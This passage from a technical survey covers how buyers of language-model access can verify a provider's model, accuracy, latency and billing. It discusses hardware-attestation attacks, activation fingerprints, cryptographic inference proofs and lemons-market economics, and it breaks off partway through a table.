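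KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says that an attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker might have, and leaves no trace. According to the Ritual author's essay, WireTap took under 45 minutes to obtain a key and TEE.fail took about 15. SecurityWeek reported that WireTap's key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted.

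*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for current model services because its attack works against TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. The researchers used a stolen key to sign reports for software running without any TEE. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

On AMD's newest servers, the researchers extracted keys that an ordinary program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. They didn't obtain AMD's report-signing key, but a server owner who extracted the key that signs Duddu and He's answer records could sign answers from any model.

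The attack also defeated GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from another computer as if it belonged to their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't need to steal a key from the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud software, explains that the processor is the trust anchor for attestation in NVIDIA's confidential mode. A buyer relies on the measured program in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU's report belongs to the attached GPU. With a forged processor report, a seller can claim that this program is running when it isn't.

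### How the companies responded

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, when it responded to the two earlier attacks. It recommended an optional integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and said that anyone relying on a platform should understand how it is physically protected.

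AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigation either, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces none for the type of attack used in Battering RAM.

The cause is that server TEEs are designed to encrypt the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version can protect a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said it couldn't change the encryption on existing processors.

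The blockchain networks had to respond themselves. According to the Ritual author's essay, every network that published a response either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so. Secret Network, one of WireTap's targets, now lets machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure join without manual approval. Other machines must be on an approved list or win a network vote.

### Attacks through software

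Owners may not have to open the server to bypass its protections. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used only software on the host to read and change protected memory on AMD SEV-SNP, and also forged attestation reports.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret of AMD's Milan server processors using only software. The processor derives its report-signing keys from this secret, so anyone who has it can forge a report for any firmware version, including one with every known fix.

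AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that the first step of this attack has been impossible on its firmware since 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that the rest required no action because it depended on that older flaw. This is reassuring only if the machine's owner is honest, because a dishonest owner can choose which firmware to run and hide the choice with a forged report. Buyers could protect themselves by refusing all reports from Milan processors.

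Other software attacks leak secrets without directly forging a report. StackWarp, published in January 2026, can recover a private key from a single faulty signature made inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, according to The Hacker News (2026). Another group extracted key material from AMD machines by measuring their power use. AMD said a configuration option can stop the host from reading those measurements. If the seller configures the host, the buyer needs evidence that the seller used that option.

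Researchers have continued to find attacks on Intel and AMD processors. In September, The Hacker News (2026) reported on DDRop, an attack that breaks both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

### What one stolen key is worth

A provider with one stolen signing key can forge certificates for any model, any benchmark score and any number of receipts, while running the models on ordinary servers. One false accuracy score can mislead every buyer who reads it. A privacy breach is more limited, because an attacker can read only the prompts that reach a machine it controls.

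Suppose a provider secretly serves the 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model on one H100 instead of the full-precision version on two. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, the provider saves $48 a day for each copy of the model it runs. That would pay for $1,000 of equipment in three weeks with one copy, or in about five hours with 100.

Buyers who pooled their reports could still find signs of the stolen key if the provider used it for all 100 copies. Each processor has a unique identifier, which the chipmaker's certificate ties to the signing key, so the reports would all appear to come from the same processor. The buyers could also add up their receipts and find that one machine had supposedly generated more tokens than it could. A server with eight B200s produced about 6,000 tokens per second in one benchmark, so receipts for 50,000 per second from one such server would be implausible.

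A careful dishonest seller could instead extract a key from every server. Doing this for 100 servers, at 15 minutes each, would take 25 hours of work, and more employees might learn of the fraud.

Once buyers learn that a key was stolen, they also can't tell which of the reports signed with it are genuine. A transparency log shows when each report was published, but even the earliest reports could be forged, because the owner could have taken the key on the day the server arrived.

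### Tying reports to a known data centre

An ordinary attestation report doesn't say where the machine is. Several schemes add this information by having an organisation vouch for particular processors.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simple version. The organisation reads each processor's identifier and signs a certificate containing it. The buyer's software verifies the attestation report as usual, then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere fails this check because it belongs to a different processor. The extra check took about five milliseconds.

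| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Works only on AMD processors, and mainly for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only on Intel processors |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The buyer has to trust that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a security chip or a virtual version of one | Adds another component to trust, and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
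| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Someone has to verify each processor's location |

Sakurai reports that Intel now ships its endorsements with its attestation software. The Ritual author, apparently writing a few months earlier, described the tools as unreleased. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the paper behind Data Center Execution Assurance, is separate from the alliance of the same name, although the alliance plans to use the paper's method.

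These schemes work best when the provider rents from a large cloud that doesn't sell the model. Even there, the evidence differs between companies. The Ritual author's essay compares the three largest:

- Google signs no statement that an ordinary Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine is in its data centre. A seller could therefore claim to rent from Google while using its own machine. Google does sign such evidence for a more restricted service called Confidential Space.
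- Microsoft signs a statement that the machine is in Azure. However, the hardware report measures a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's system, and outsiders can't confirm that the running copy matches the published source code.
- AWS signs one document covering both the software and its location. Its Nitro Enclaves don't encrypt memory, so the essay doesn't count them as hardware TEEs, and the buyer has to trust AWS for everything.

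Location evidence helps much less when the provider owns the data centre. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines, but here the organisation is the provider, which would itself be the possible attacker. A certificate from the provider would prove only that the provider has the machine. If the provider keeps its servers in another company's building, that company could sign the certificate instead, but this would help little if the provider's staff could open the servers unsupervised.

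Anonymous operators can use these schemes if they rent machines from a known cloud. An operator who runs a server at home has nobody independent to vouch for the machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a way to identify consumer graphics cards and their network location without special hardware. Knowing a card's location would still not show whether its operator had tampered with it.

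### Updates and revocation

Firmware updates can fix many software flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities, one of which could let the host take full control of a trust domain. Intel supplied fixes in late 2025, before the planned disclosure in February 2026, and then started a process that lets buyers' software check whether a machine has the updates.

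AMD has also released fixes for attacks it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware released in November and December 2025 to mitigate a physical attack on its security processor.

Fixes can take months to reach every machine. The Hacker News reported that AMD issued its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall, two attacks on AMD hardware, on August 12, 2026, but planned to send further firmware to server makers only in November and December. Until an update arrives, a buyer must either accept machines with a known flaw or reject honest providers that are still waiting for the fix. A dishonest provider may prefer to keep the flaw, so the buyer's software has to enforce a deadline for installing the update.

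Updates don't solve the physical attacks, and checking the firmware version is no help if the owner can forge the version number.

Revoking a stolen key works only if someone discovers the theft. A cloud company may notice tampering and withdraw its certificate for that processor, which Sakurai expects to be faster than waiting for the chipmaker to act. But a provider that stole a key from its own server has no reason to report it. Buyers would need other evidence, such as a processor identifier that appears in too many places or an outside test that detects a different model.

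### Using two vendors or two operators

Schnabl and colleagues suggested repeating an audit on several kinds of TEE. If an attacker had a 10% chance of forging a report from each of two vendors' TEEs, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 1% chance of forging both.

The chances of each machine being compromised aren't independent if the same provider owns both. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, and an owner willing to tamper with one server could tamper with the other. Using two vendors protects better against a software flaw specific to one of them, or against one vendor losing control of its keys.

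Using two unrelated operators gives better protection. The Ritual author's essay notes that integrity improves as more operators run the same work, because a single honest one can reveal a discrepancy. Privacy gets worse, as it does when an audit uses several kinds of TEE. A developer willing to accept less privacy could have its benchmark run in two clouds and publish both scores, which should agree within the margin of error.

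This is harder to apply to everyday service. The provider would have to pay to generate each answer twice, and unaltered copies of a model often produce different text for the same prompt.

### Physical inspection

Inspectors could make unannounced visits and look for tampering. If the provider had tampered with one of its 1,000 servers, an inspector who opened 50 at random would have a 5% chance of picking that server. The provider might also have removed the device it used for tampering by then, because it needs the device only until it has the key. Locked cages, seals and cameras would have to be in place from the day the server arrived.

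Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the servers that run the cheap model. They could pick a server that was answering customers, start it with their own software and compare its processor's identifier with the one in the reports customers had received. If the provider used one stolen key across many servers, most of the identifiers wouldn't match. If 30% of servers were rigged this way, checking ten at random would find at least one 97% of the time.

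A provider that had extracted a separate key from every server would pass this check. The provider might also move traffic away when inspectors arrived, so the inspectors should choose servers from customers' recent reports, not from a list the provider supplies.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance already has people verify in person that particular processors are in a given company's data centre. The Ritual author doubts that this can scale, since someone has to check each processor. In-person checks may be practical for a developer with a few large sites, but not for thousands of machines in people's homes.

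### Auditable hardware or a higher price for cheating

Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs to verify AI agreements. Outsiders can't inspect the chips' designs or manufacture, and they have to trust a few companies to create and guard the keys. Gloria Z cites projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security chips, as evidence that more open hardware is possible.

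Open designs would help with some of the recent failures more than others. AMD publishes nothing about how its processors protect the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted. If it had, outside reviewers might have found that weakness earlier. Intel, by contrast, had disclosed the limits of its memory encryption four years before TEE.fail. An auditor could confirm that weakness, but fixing it would require a design that encrypts large amounts of memory without slowing the machine too much.

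Researchers are also working on chips that derive their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. In the essay, the Ritual author describes one such project as a four-year programme and expects it to take years to build complete TEEs that don't depend on trusting a vendor or operator.

Others think protection only needs to make cheating too expensive. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, saying that the technology exists to make it too costly to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. Glaze doubts that a cloud company would order employees to steal from customers when "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". The same reasoning applies to a large provider that forges certificates. The equipment costs $1,000, but the provider would also need several employees to keep the secret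 and would risk lawsuits and the loss of its customers.

These views differ partly because they assume different opponents. Gloria Z is concerned with treaties, where a government might control the data centre and put pressure on the chipmaker. A model seller usually wants to save money on GPUs, and Intel or NVIDIA would have little reason to help it cheat. For ordinary commercial disputes, a report from a large cloud with no stake in the sale is probably good enough, especially if the buyer also runs outside tests. A large provider's report on its own machines is less convincing, but the provider has a reputation and assets to lose. An anonymous operator may have neither, so a network that accepts its reports needs another deterrent, such as a deposit that the operator forfeits if caught cheating.

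## Proofs that do not rely on trusted hardware

A provider with physical access to its servers may be able to forge hardware reports, so a buyer may prefer evidence from the computation itself. A verifier that has the model's weights can repeat part of the work and compare intermediate results. If the weights are secret, the provider can supply a mathematical proof, but producing one takes far more computation than generating the answer.

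### Fingerprints of a model's activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and for every token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activations depend directly on the model's weights, so they reveal much more about the model than its text does, but they take up a lot of space. For Llama 3.1 70B, the last layer's activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens would fill 6.7 terabytes, according to *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025).

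The method keeps only the 128 largest activations from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. A plain list of 128 positions and values would take 768 bytes. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through these 128 points, so the provider can store its coefficients instead, and the verifier can recover each value by putting its position into the polynomial. The fingerprint then takes 258 bytes.

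To check an answer, the verifier runs the advertised model over the prompt and the finished answer together. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time. The verifier then compares the largest activations from this run with those in the fingerprint.

The two sets rarely match exactly because machines round differently. Ong and colleagues chose the largest activations because rounding affects them least. Computers store these values in a kind of scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. For 16-bit models, the verifier rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match.

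| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs | At most 20 |
| Same model with different software for one step | At most 28 |
| Limit for rejection | More than 38 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues set the limits after analysing some of the same measurements, so it might do worse on hardware they didn't try.

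A provider can exploit the tolerance by making changes small enough to stay within it. Preliminary tests distinguished 8-bit inference from 16-bit, but only by a small margin, and Ong and colleagues think the verifier may need the same hardware and software as the provider to do this reliably. Slight retraining is also hard to detect.

A larger gap is that the fingerprint doesn't show which model wrote the answer. A provider could have a smaller model write it, then run the advertised model once over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint. This would avoid the slow step of writing with the advertised model.

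*DiFR* addresses this by making the random choice of tokens repeatable. In one common method, the serving program adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed, the starting value for the random numbers, should pick the same token unless the highest totals are very close. If a cheaper model wrote the answer, many of its tokens will have totals well below that of the verifier's choice. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the method also detects 4-bit weights, a wrong seed and a changed temperature, and that it works with unmodified vLLM.

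Both methods require the verifier to have the weights and the complete text, including any hidden prompt and reasoning. The buyer of the open 70-billion-parameter model could hire an auditor to run either method, but a customer of a closed model would need the developer to share the weights and any hidden text with the customer or an auditor.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a method for services that already use cryptography to keep data private. The method combines noisy fingerprints of the model's token scores with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read in full. For one pass through Llama 2 7B, it was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method, but its guarantees are weaker.

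The numerical differences can sometimes be removed instead of tolerated. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines verifiers who repeat the conversion of a model to 4 bits and compare the resulting files. Different machines produce slightly different files, and a verifier who accepts all of them may miss tampering with up to 0.02 to 0.2% of the weights, which is 14 to 140 million weights in a 70-billion-parameter model. One compiler setting made the files identical on every machine tested, so an ordinary hash comparison was enough. As of September 2026, this setting was not the default in the widely used program llama.cpp.

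### Proofs that anyone can check

To use a cryptographic proof, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. For each answer, it then proves that the committed weights produce that answer from the request. The proof software represents the model as a large set of equations and combines them so that a few random checks would almost certainly expose a false one. The verifier doesn't need the weights or a trusted chip. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

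VeriRouter's proofs cover a gateway's choice of model, and the proofs timed for TokenProv cover the arithmetic of a bill. Running a language model is a much larger computation. zkLLM (2024) could prove that computation for models of up to 13 billion parameters, taking just under 15 minutes per inference.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. One H100 proves about 111 tokens per second when it processes 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes FlashProve alongside a competing design.

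By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the window. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. If the provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a valid proof of the shorter reply.

Sable's proofs cover every token in the reply, the stopping rule and the random choice of tokens. Sable proved a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5 32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights. Sable doesn't suit closed models, because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights.

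All three systems prove an integer version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original, because their equations need exact arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 32B chose the same most probable token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These differences don't necessarily make the output worse. Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU.

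The integer version and the ordinary 16-bit model sometimes produce different text, so a provider that wants to reliably prove its answers with the integer version has to serve that version to customers. The contract should name the integer version, and any certified accuracy score should come from it.

### FlashProve-Next and its thresholds

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove what an ordinary service actually ran, without converting the model to integers. The provider commits once to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Each proof then establishes that the provider holds a computation trace, a record of the intermediate values, with these properties:

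1. The trace is consistent with the committed configuration.
2. It produced the visible response to this request, including any hidden reasoning along the way.
3. The share of computation outside the permitted rounding error is below σ, and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule is below ρ.

The proof doesn't show which machine did the work or when. Song argues that a cheating provider gains nothing from this, because making a valid trace afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest inference.

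While the model runs, the service records the inputs and outputs of its main operations. Afterwards, the prover selects random pieces and checks each output against the recorded inputs, allowing for the rounding error that the number format can cause. Each check starts from recorded values, so errors from earlier layers don't build up.

By default, both σ and ρ are 0.5. If at least half of the computation is wrong, one random sample misses the fault at most half the time. A provider might also discard an unlucky proof and try again with new random choices. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which explains the need for 105 samples:

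2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion

The protocol takes 105 samples from each of three pools (reading the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens), or 315 in total. Lowering both thresholds to 0.1 would require 2,073 samples and make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

The default thresholds are much looser than the ε of 0.02 in the earlier contract example. A provider could replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song defends them by arguing that the usual ways of saving money affect far more of the computation. In tests on Qwen3 0.6B, a 4-bit copy put every unit of computation outside the limits, because the accounting rule counts a whole unit as bad if any operation in it fails. A provider that sent one request in a thousand to another model could not prove that request.

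The defence is less convincing for billing. The earlier bill covered 3,000 output tokens, including 2,600 of hidden reasoning. If the provider added 1,300 junk tokens to the reasoning, they would make up 30% of the output, well below the 50% limit. The provider could charge for them and still produce a valid proof.

A provider may also be able to skip some computation while staying within the permitted rounding error. When a model reads a long document, much of its work goes into attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Song found that skipping the least important parts could avoid 52 to 55% of the computation at 32,768 tokens without exceeding the permitted error. Recording one more number per attention calculation reduced this to 33 to 37%. These figures are upper bounds, because the test assumed that the provider knew in advance which parts mattered least.

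Honest providers also have to configure their software carefully. In one test of two operations, 2,268 of 3,024 rows failed with a default setting of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, although nobody had cheated.

### Proving time and model size

Song's first complete proof, with 315 samples of a short reply from Qwen3 0.6B, took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card, about 1,009 times as long as generating the reply. A later version took 570 seconds on a larger card, about 103 times as long as generation. It used 153 samples because an outside party supplied the randomness after the provider had committed to its trace, which limits retries. The chance of missing a violation was also higher, at up to one in a million.

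| System | Model | Proving time | Multiple of inference time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 803 s per inference | Not comparable | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 70 to 95 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3 0.6B | 570 s for one reply | About 103 | Yes |

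Ong and colleagues list zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but Song lists it as the time to produce one, which fits the figure of just under 15 minutes. The multiples also have different baselines. Song's is a GPU serving one request at a time, which is an inefficient way to use it, so the multiple would be higher if the baseline were a busy server.

FlashProve-Next hasn't yet been demonstrated on a complete model as large as most commercial ones. Song also proved a reply from Qwen3 4B, but used only six samples instead of 153, too few for strong assurance. The result for a 30-billion-parameter model covers only one component, reveals the weights used, and doesn't link the calculation to the answer the customer received.

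Song suggests proving 1% of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. Proving a reply costs 103 times as much as inference, so this would roughly double the provider's computing bill. A provider that cheated on one request in a thousand would be caught on average once every 100,000 requests.

### Checking random parts of the work

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduced the computation enough to prove parts of a run of Llama 2 70B. They divided the run into 163 chunks and committed to the values passing between them. The prover then proved the first and last chunks, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. This took 1,259 seconds on a server with 2 terabytes of memory.

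If only one middle chunk is wrong, the audit has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of selecting it. An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of finding it. Widespread changes are easier to catch. If a provider rounded the whole model to 4 bits and this made half of the middle chunks wrong, three random samples would include a bad one about 88% of the time.

The provider must commit before it knows which chunks the auditor will choose. In a test on GPT-2, when a cheating prover could generate the random choices itself, each attempt to find a selection that avoided the false chunk took only 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want the auditor or a public source to supply the randomness. Their prototype uses an integer version of the model and doesn't hide the weights.

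*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) drops the full proof. The provider stores its computation in a Merkle tree and reveals values along randomly chosen paths. This cut proving time for Llama 2 7B from minutes to milliseconds.

For closed models, someone has to repeat the sampled work without showing the weights to the customer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use a TEE for this. Their system, AFTune, works in four steps:

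1. The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs, saves the values passing between blocks of layers and sends their hashes to the customer.
2. The customer later chooses a block to audit.
3. A TEE loads that block's weights and saved values, checks the hashes and repeats the calculation.
4. The TEE compares the results, allowing for rounding, and tells the customer only whether they match.

The same procedure can check whether a provider fine-tuned a model as agreed. The TEE needs only enough memory for one block, and the main computation can run on chips without one. However, the customer still has to trust the processor's maker, and an owner who stole the attestation key could forge the audit's result.

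### Freivalds' test

A TEE can also check a GPU's work while the model is writing. Most of that work is matrix multiplication, and Freivalds' test can check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose the TEE asks the GPU to multiply two matrices, written here with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the GPU returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. The TEE picks a random vector r, say (1, 1), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

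Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)

A(Br) = (11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93)

Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The second numbers differ, so the TEE rejects the product. With r = (1, 0), both sides would have been (19, 43) and the TEE would have missed the error. If every entry of r is randomly 0 or 1, one test catches a wrong product at least half the time, and the chance that 20 tests all miss it is at most about one in a million.

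For n by n matrices, the standard method of multiplication takes n³ multiplications and the test takes 3n². The test therefore takes more work for 2 by 2 matrices (12 multiplications against 8), but at n = 4,096 it takes about 50 million against 69 billion. Running the test 20 times at that size would take about a seventieth of the work of the standard method.

Lim and Yong point out that a customer can't use Freivalds' test on a closed model, because the test requires the weights themselves, not just a commitment to them. In a hybrid system, the TEE holds the weights and does the checking. Earlier hybrids sent matrix multiplications to the GPU, checked them with Freivalds' test and did everything else in the TEE. This is slow for language models, because attention produces large matrices that have to move between the TEE and the GPU.

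*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, which leaves the main attention calculations on the GPU. A confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor checks them with new tests designed for rounded numbers. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the earlier approach for 6,000-token prompts. For 10,000-token outputs, it generated tokens 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast.

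VeriAttn works with any GPU, so it could help a provider whose GPUs lack a confidential mode. It doesn't protect data on the GPU from the machine's owner, and a forged processor report would defeat it. A provider whose GPUs have a confidential mode would probably find it simpler to run the whole model in that mode.

### The four clauses compared

| | Outside tests | Fingerprints | Cryptographic proofs | Full TEEs |
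|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer needs | Access to the service, and usually a reference copy | A verifier with the weights and full text | A provider willing to produce proofs | A provider willing to share attestation, and hardware its owner can't tamper with |
| Identity | Detect many substitutions, but few 8-bit copies | Strong for different models, weaker for 8-bit inference | Strong for the parts proved, within any thresholds | Strong for every signed answer |
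| Accuracy | Can score the service on the buyer's questions | No score | Can prove answers to a benchmark | Can sign a benchmark score |
| Latency | Measure the buyer's whole wait | No evidence | No evidence | Can time work inside the TEE |
| Charge | Check prices and visible tokens | Can support a token count if the verifier sees hidden reasoning | Can cover hidden tokens, within any thresholds | Can sign the token count |

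Cryptography doesn't solve the main problems with accuracy scores, which come from the choice of questions. At 6.4 cents per request, Sable could prove the answers to a 500-question benchmark for about $32, but the proof wouldn't remove the sampling error, rule out leaked questions or make the test resemble the buyer's work.

Latency is hard to verify with a proof because the proof relates an answer to a request and contains no reliable record of how long the provider took. The same proof would be valid whether the model finished in one second or one hour. The proof's arrival time wouldn't help either, since Song's design releases proofs at fixed deadlines, even if they are ready earlier, so that their timing doesn't reveal anything about the hidden computation.

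Uptime is even harder to verify, because a provider that never receives or accepts a request has no computation to prove. Song states that "on-time delivery is not a theorem" and relies on spare capacity and retries to deliver the proofs. A buyer would still need independent probes to show an outage.

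## Markets for model access

Ideally, buyers of model access would see proof of a model's accuracy before they paid. Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2024) imagined such a marketplace in *Fortify Your Foundations*. A seller would run standard tests on its model inside a TEE, using serving code that anyone could inspect, and prove the resulting accuracy to third parties without revealing the model.

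Chrapek and colleagues give the idea a few sentences in a section on future directions, most of which they call research possibilities rather than available solutions. They tested whether Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters could run at a reasonable speed in Intel's TEEs on ordinary processors. Generation was about 5 to 11% slower than on the same machine without protection. They didn't certify any accuracy scores. Their main design protects against a dishonest cloud company but assumes that users trust the company selling the service.

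Other researchers have since built many parts of the proposal. Chantasantitam and colleagues produced attested benchmark scores on an H100. Schnabl and colleagues came closest to the full proposal, because each answer in their protocol carries a record linking it to the model's audit score. Neither system includes prices, a way to settle complaints or a remedy for cheated buyers.

Prototypes described as steps toward a marketplace often do not certify how well a model works. In *Verifiable AI*, Oasis Labs fine-tuned Llama 3 8B inside a TEE and published on a blockchain a hash of the resulting model and a hash of the record of how it was made. A buyer could learn which model and data the seller had started from, but not how well the new model worked. *WaveCommitments* (2026) is closer to a marketplace, but for speech data. Before the buyer pays, a TEE tests how much the seller's data would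 help the buyer's own model, and a published commitment ties the delivered data to that valuation.

### Hidden quality and price

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't recognise them. His best-known example was used cars, but the argument also applies to quantized models. The figures below are invented and are all per million tokens.

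| | Full precision | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Cost to the seller | $0.80 | $0.40 |

Both versions carry the same name, so they sell at one price. In a competitive market of this kind, the price equals the quality that buyers expect, given all the information available to them, as *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (2025) explains. If half the sellers serve each version, buyers expect to get 75 cents' worth:

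0.5 × $1.00 + 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.75

Sellers of the full-precision model lose 5 cents per million tokens, so they leave or switch to the 4-bit copy. Buyers come to expect the 4-bit copy, and the price falls to 50 cents. Nobody can then buy the full-precision model, although buyers value it at 20 cents more than it costs to serve.

Sellers serving full precision would stay in the market at first if they made up at least 60% of all sellers, because the price would then cover their costs. But each of them could save 40 cents by secretly switching to lower precision, so the majority might not last.

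Now suppose a certificate reliably identifies the full-precision weights. Certified access sells for $1.00 and everything else for 50 cents. A seller earns 10 cents from the 4-bit copy, or 20 cents minus the cost of certification from the full model. It will choose the full model if

price gap − extra running cost > cost of certification

$0.50 − $0.40 = $0.10

The cost of certification includes any fee and the slowdown from running in a TEE. Cai and colleagues measured a 2.9% loss of throughput on a busy H100, which would add about 2.4 cents to the 80-cent running cost. Wang and colleagues measured a 15% loss for Mistral 7B, which would add 14 cents and lead the seller to choose the 4-bit copy even if there were no fee. If the fee alone exceeded the 50-cent price gap, no seller would pay it, even one who already served the full model.

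### Certificates that change nothing

A certificate also has no effect if buyers don't check it. A seller of the 4-bit version can put the word "certified" on its own listing, and the two versions will sell at one price again. A few careful buyers don't necessarily protect the rest, because the provider can see who requests an attestation report and could send those buyers to the genuine machine and everyone else to a cheaper one. If every answer comes with a signed record, buyers can decide afterwards which answers to check, so the provider can't tell in advance which ones they will choose.

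The certificate also has to cover the property buyers are paying for. A seller can run the 4-bit copy in a TEE and truthfully certify that nobody can read the prompts. Both versions then qualify for the same privacy certificate, so it can't support separate prices.

A model can earn a good accuracy certificate and still be worse in other respects. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a user study with a simulated market in which some poor AI systems score as well on accuracy as the good ones but are worse in another respect, so their sellers have a reason to advertise the accuracy score. The 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B that nearly matched the original on MMLU could earn almost the same certificate. A buyer whose work MMLU doesn't test would need a different test or a certificate of the weights.

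### What prices reveal about existing providers

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well prices predict quality in the real market. The researchers sent requests for six open models through a public gateway, choosing the provider each time. Prices for the same model differed by up to 8.8 times between providers. On a short mathematics test, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 providers.

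Across larger benchmarks, price was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (the median correlation was +0.05), though more expensive providers were consistently faster. Quantization labels were also a poor guide to accuracy, because endpoints that advertised the same quantization could differ sharply. One deployment of Llama 3.3 70B performed almost normally on a knowledge test but was severely degraded on reasoning.

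This market hasn't collapsed the way Akerlof's argument predicts. When He and colleagues chose the cheapest reliable provider that scored within five points of the best one, they typically paid half the most expensive provider's price. Good, cheap sellers therefore exist, perhaps because some run their hardware more efficiently. A certificate could help them show that their low prices don't come from a degraded model.

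A gateway can also find these sellers by testing them. A router designed by He and colleagues sends customers' requests to a cheap provider only after tests show that the provider handles that kind of task well. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a platform that learns which providers meet a quality threshold, though its experiments used simulated providers.

Test results go out of date. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 days, the best choice had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases. The causes included rate limits, providers leaving the market and occasional drops in quality. A hash of the model's weights would detect a change of model but not an outage, so a gateway would still have to test providers regularly.

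### One listing from end to end

To sell the 70-billion-parameter model at full precision with a certified score of 80%, a provider can combine parts of several designs into one listing.

| Step | What the buyer gets | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Certified score | A result on a named test, with the number of questions and runs | Hardware for the calculation, an evaluator for the questions |
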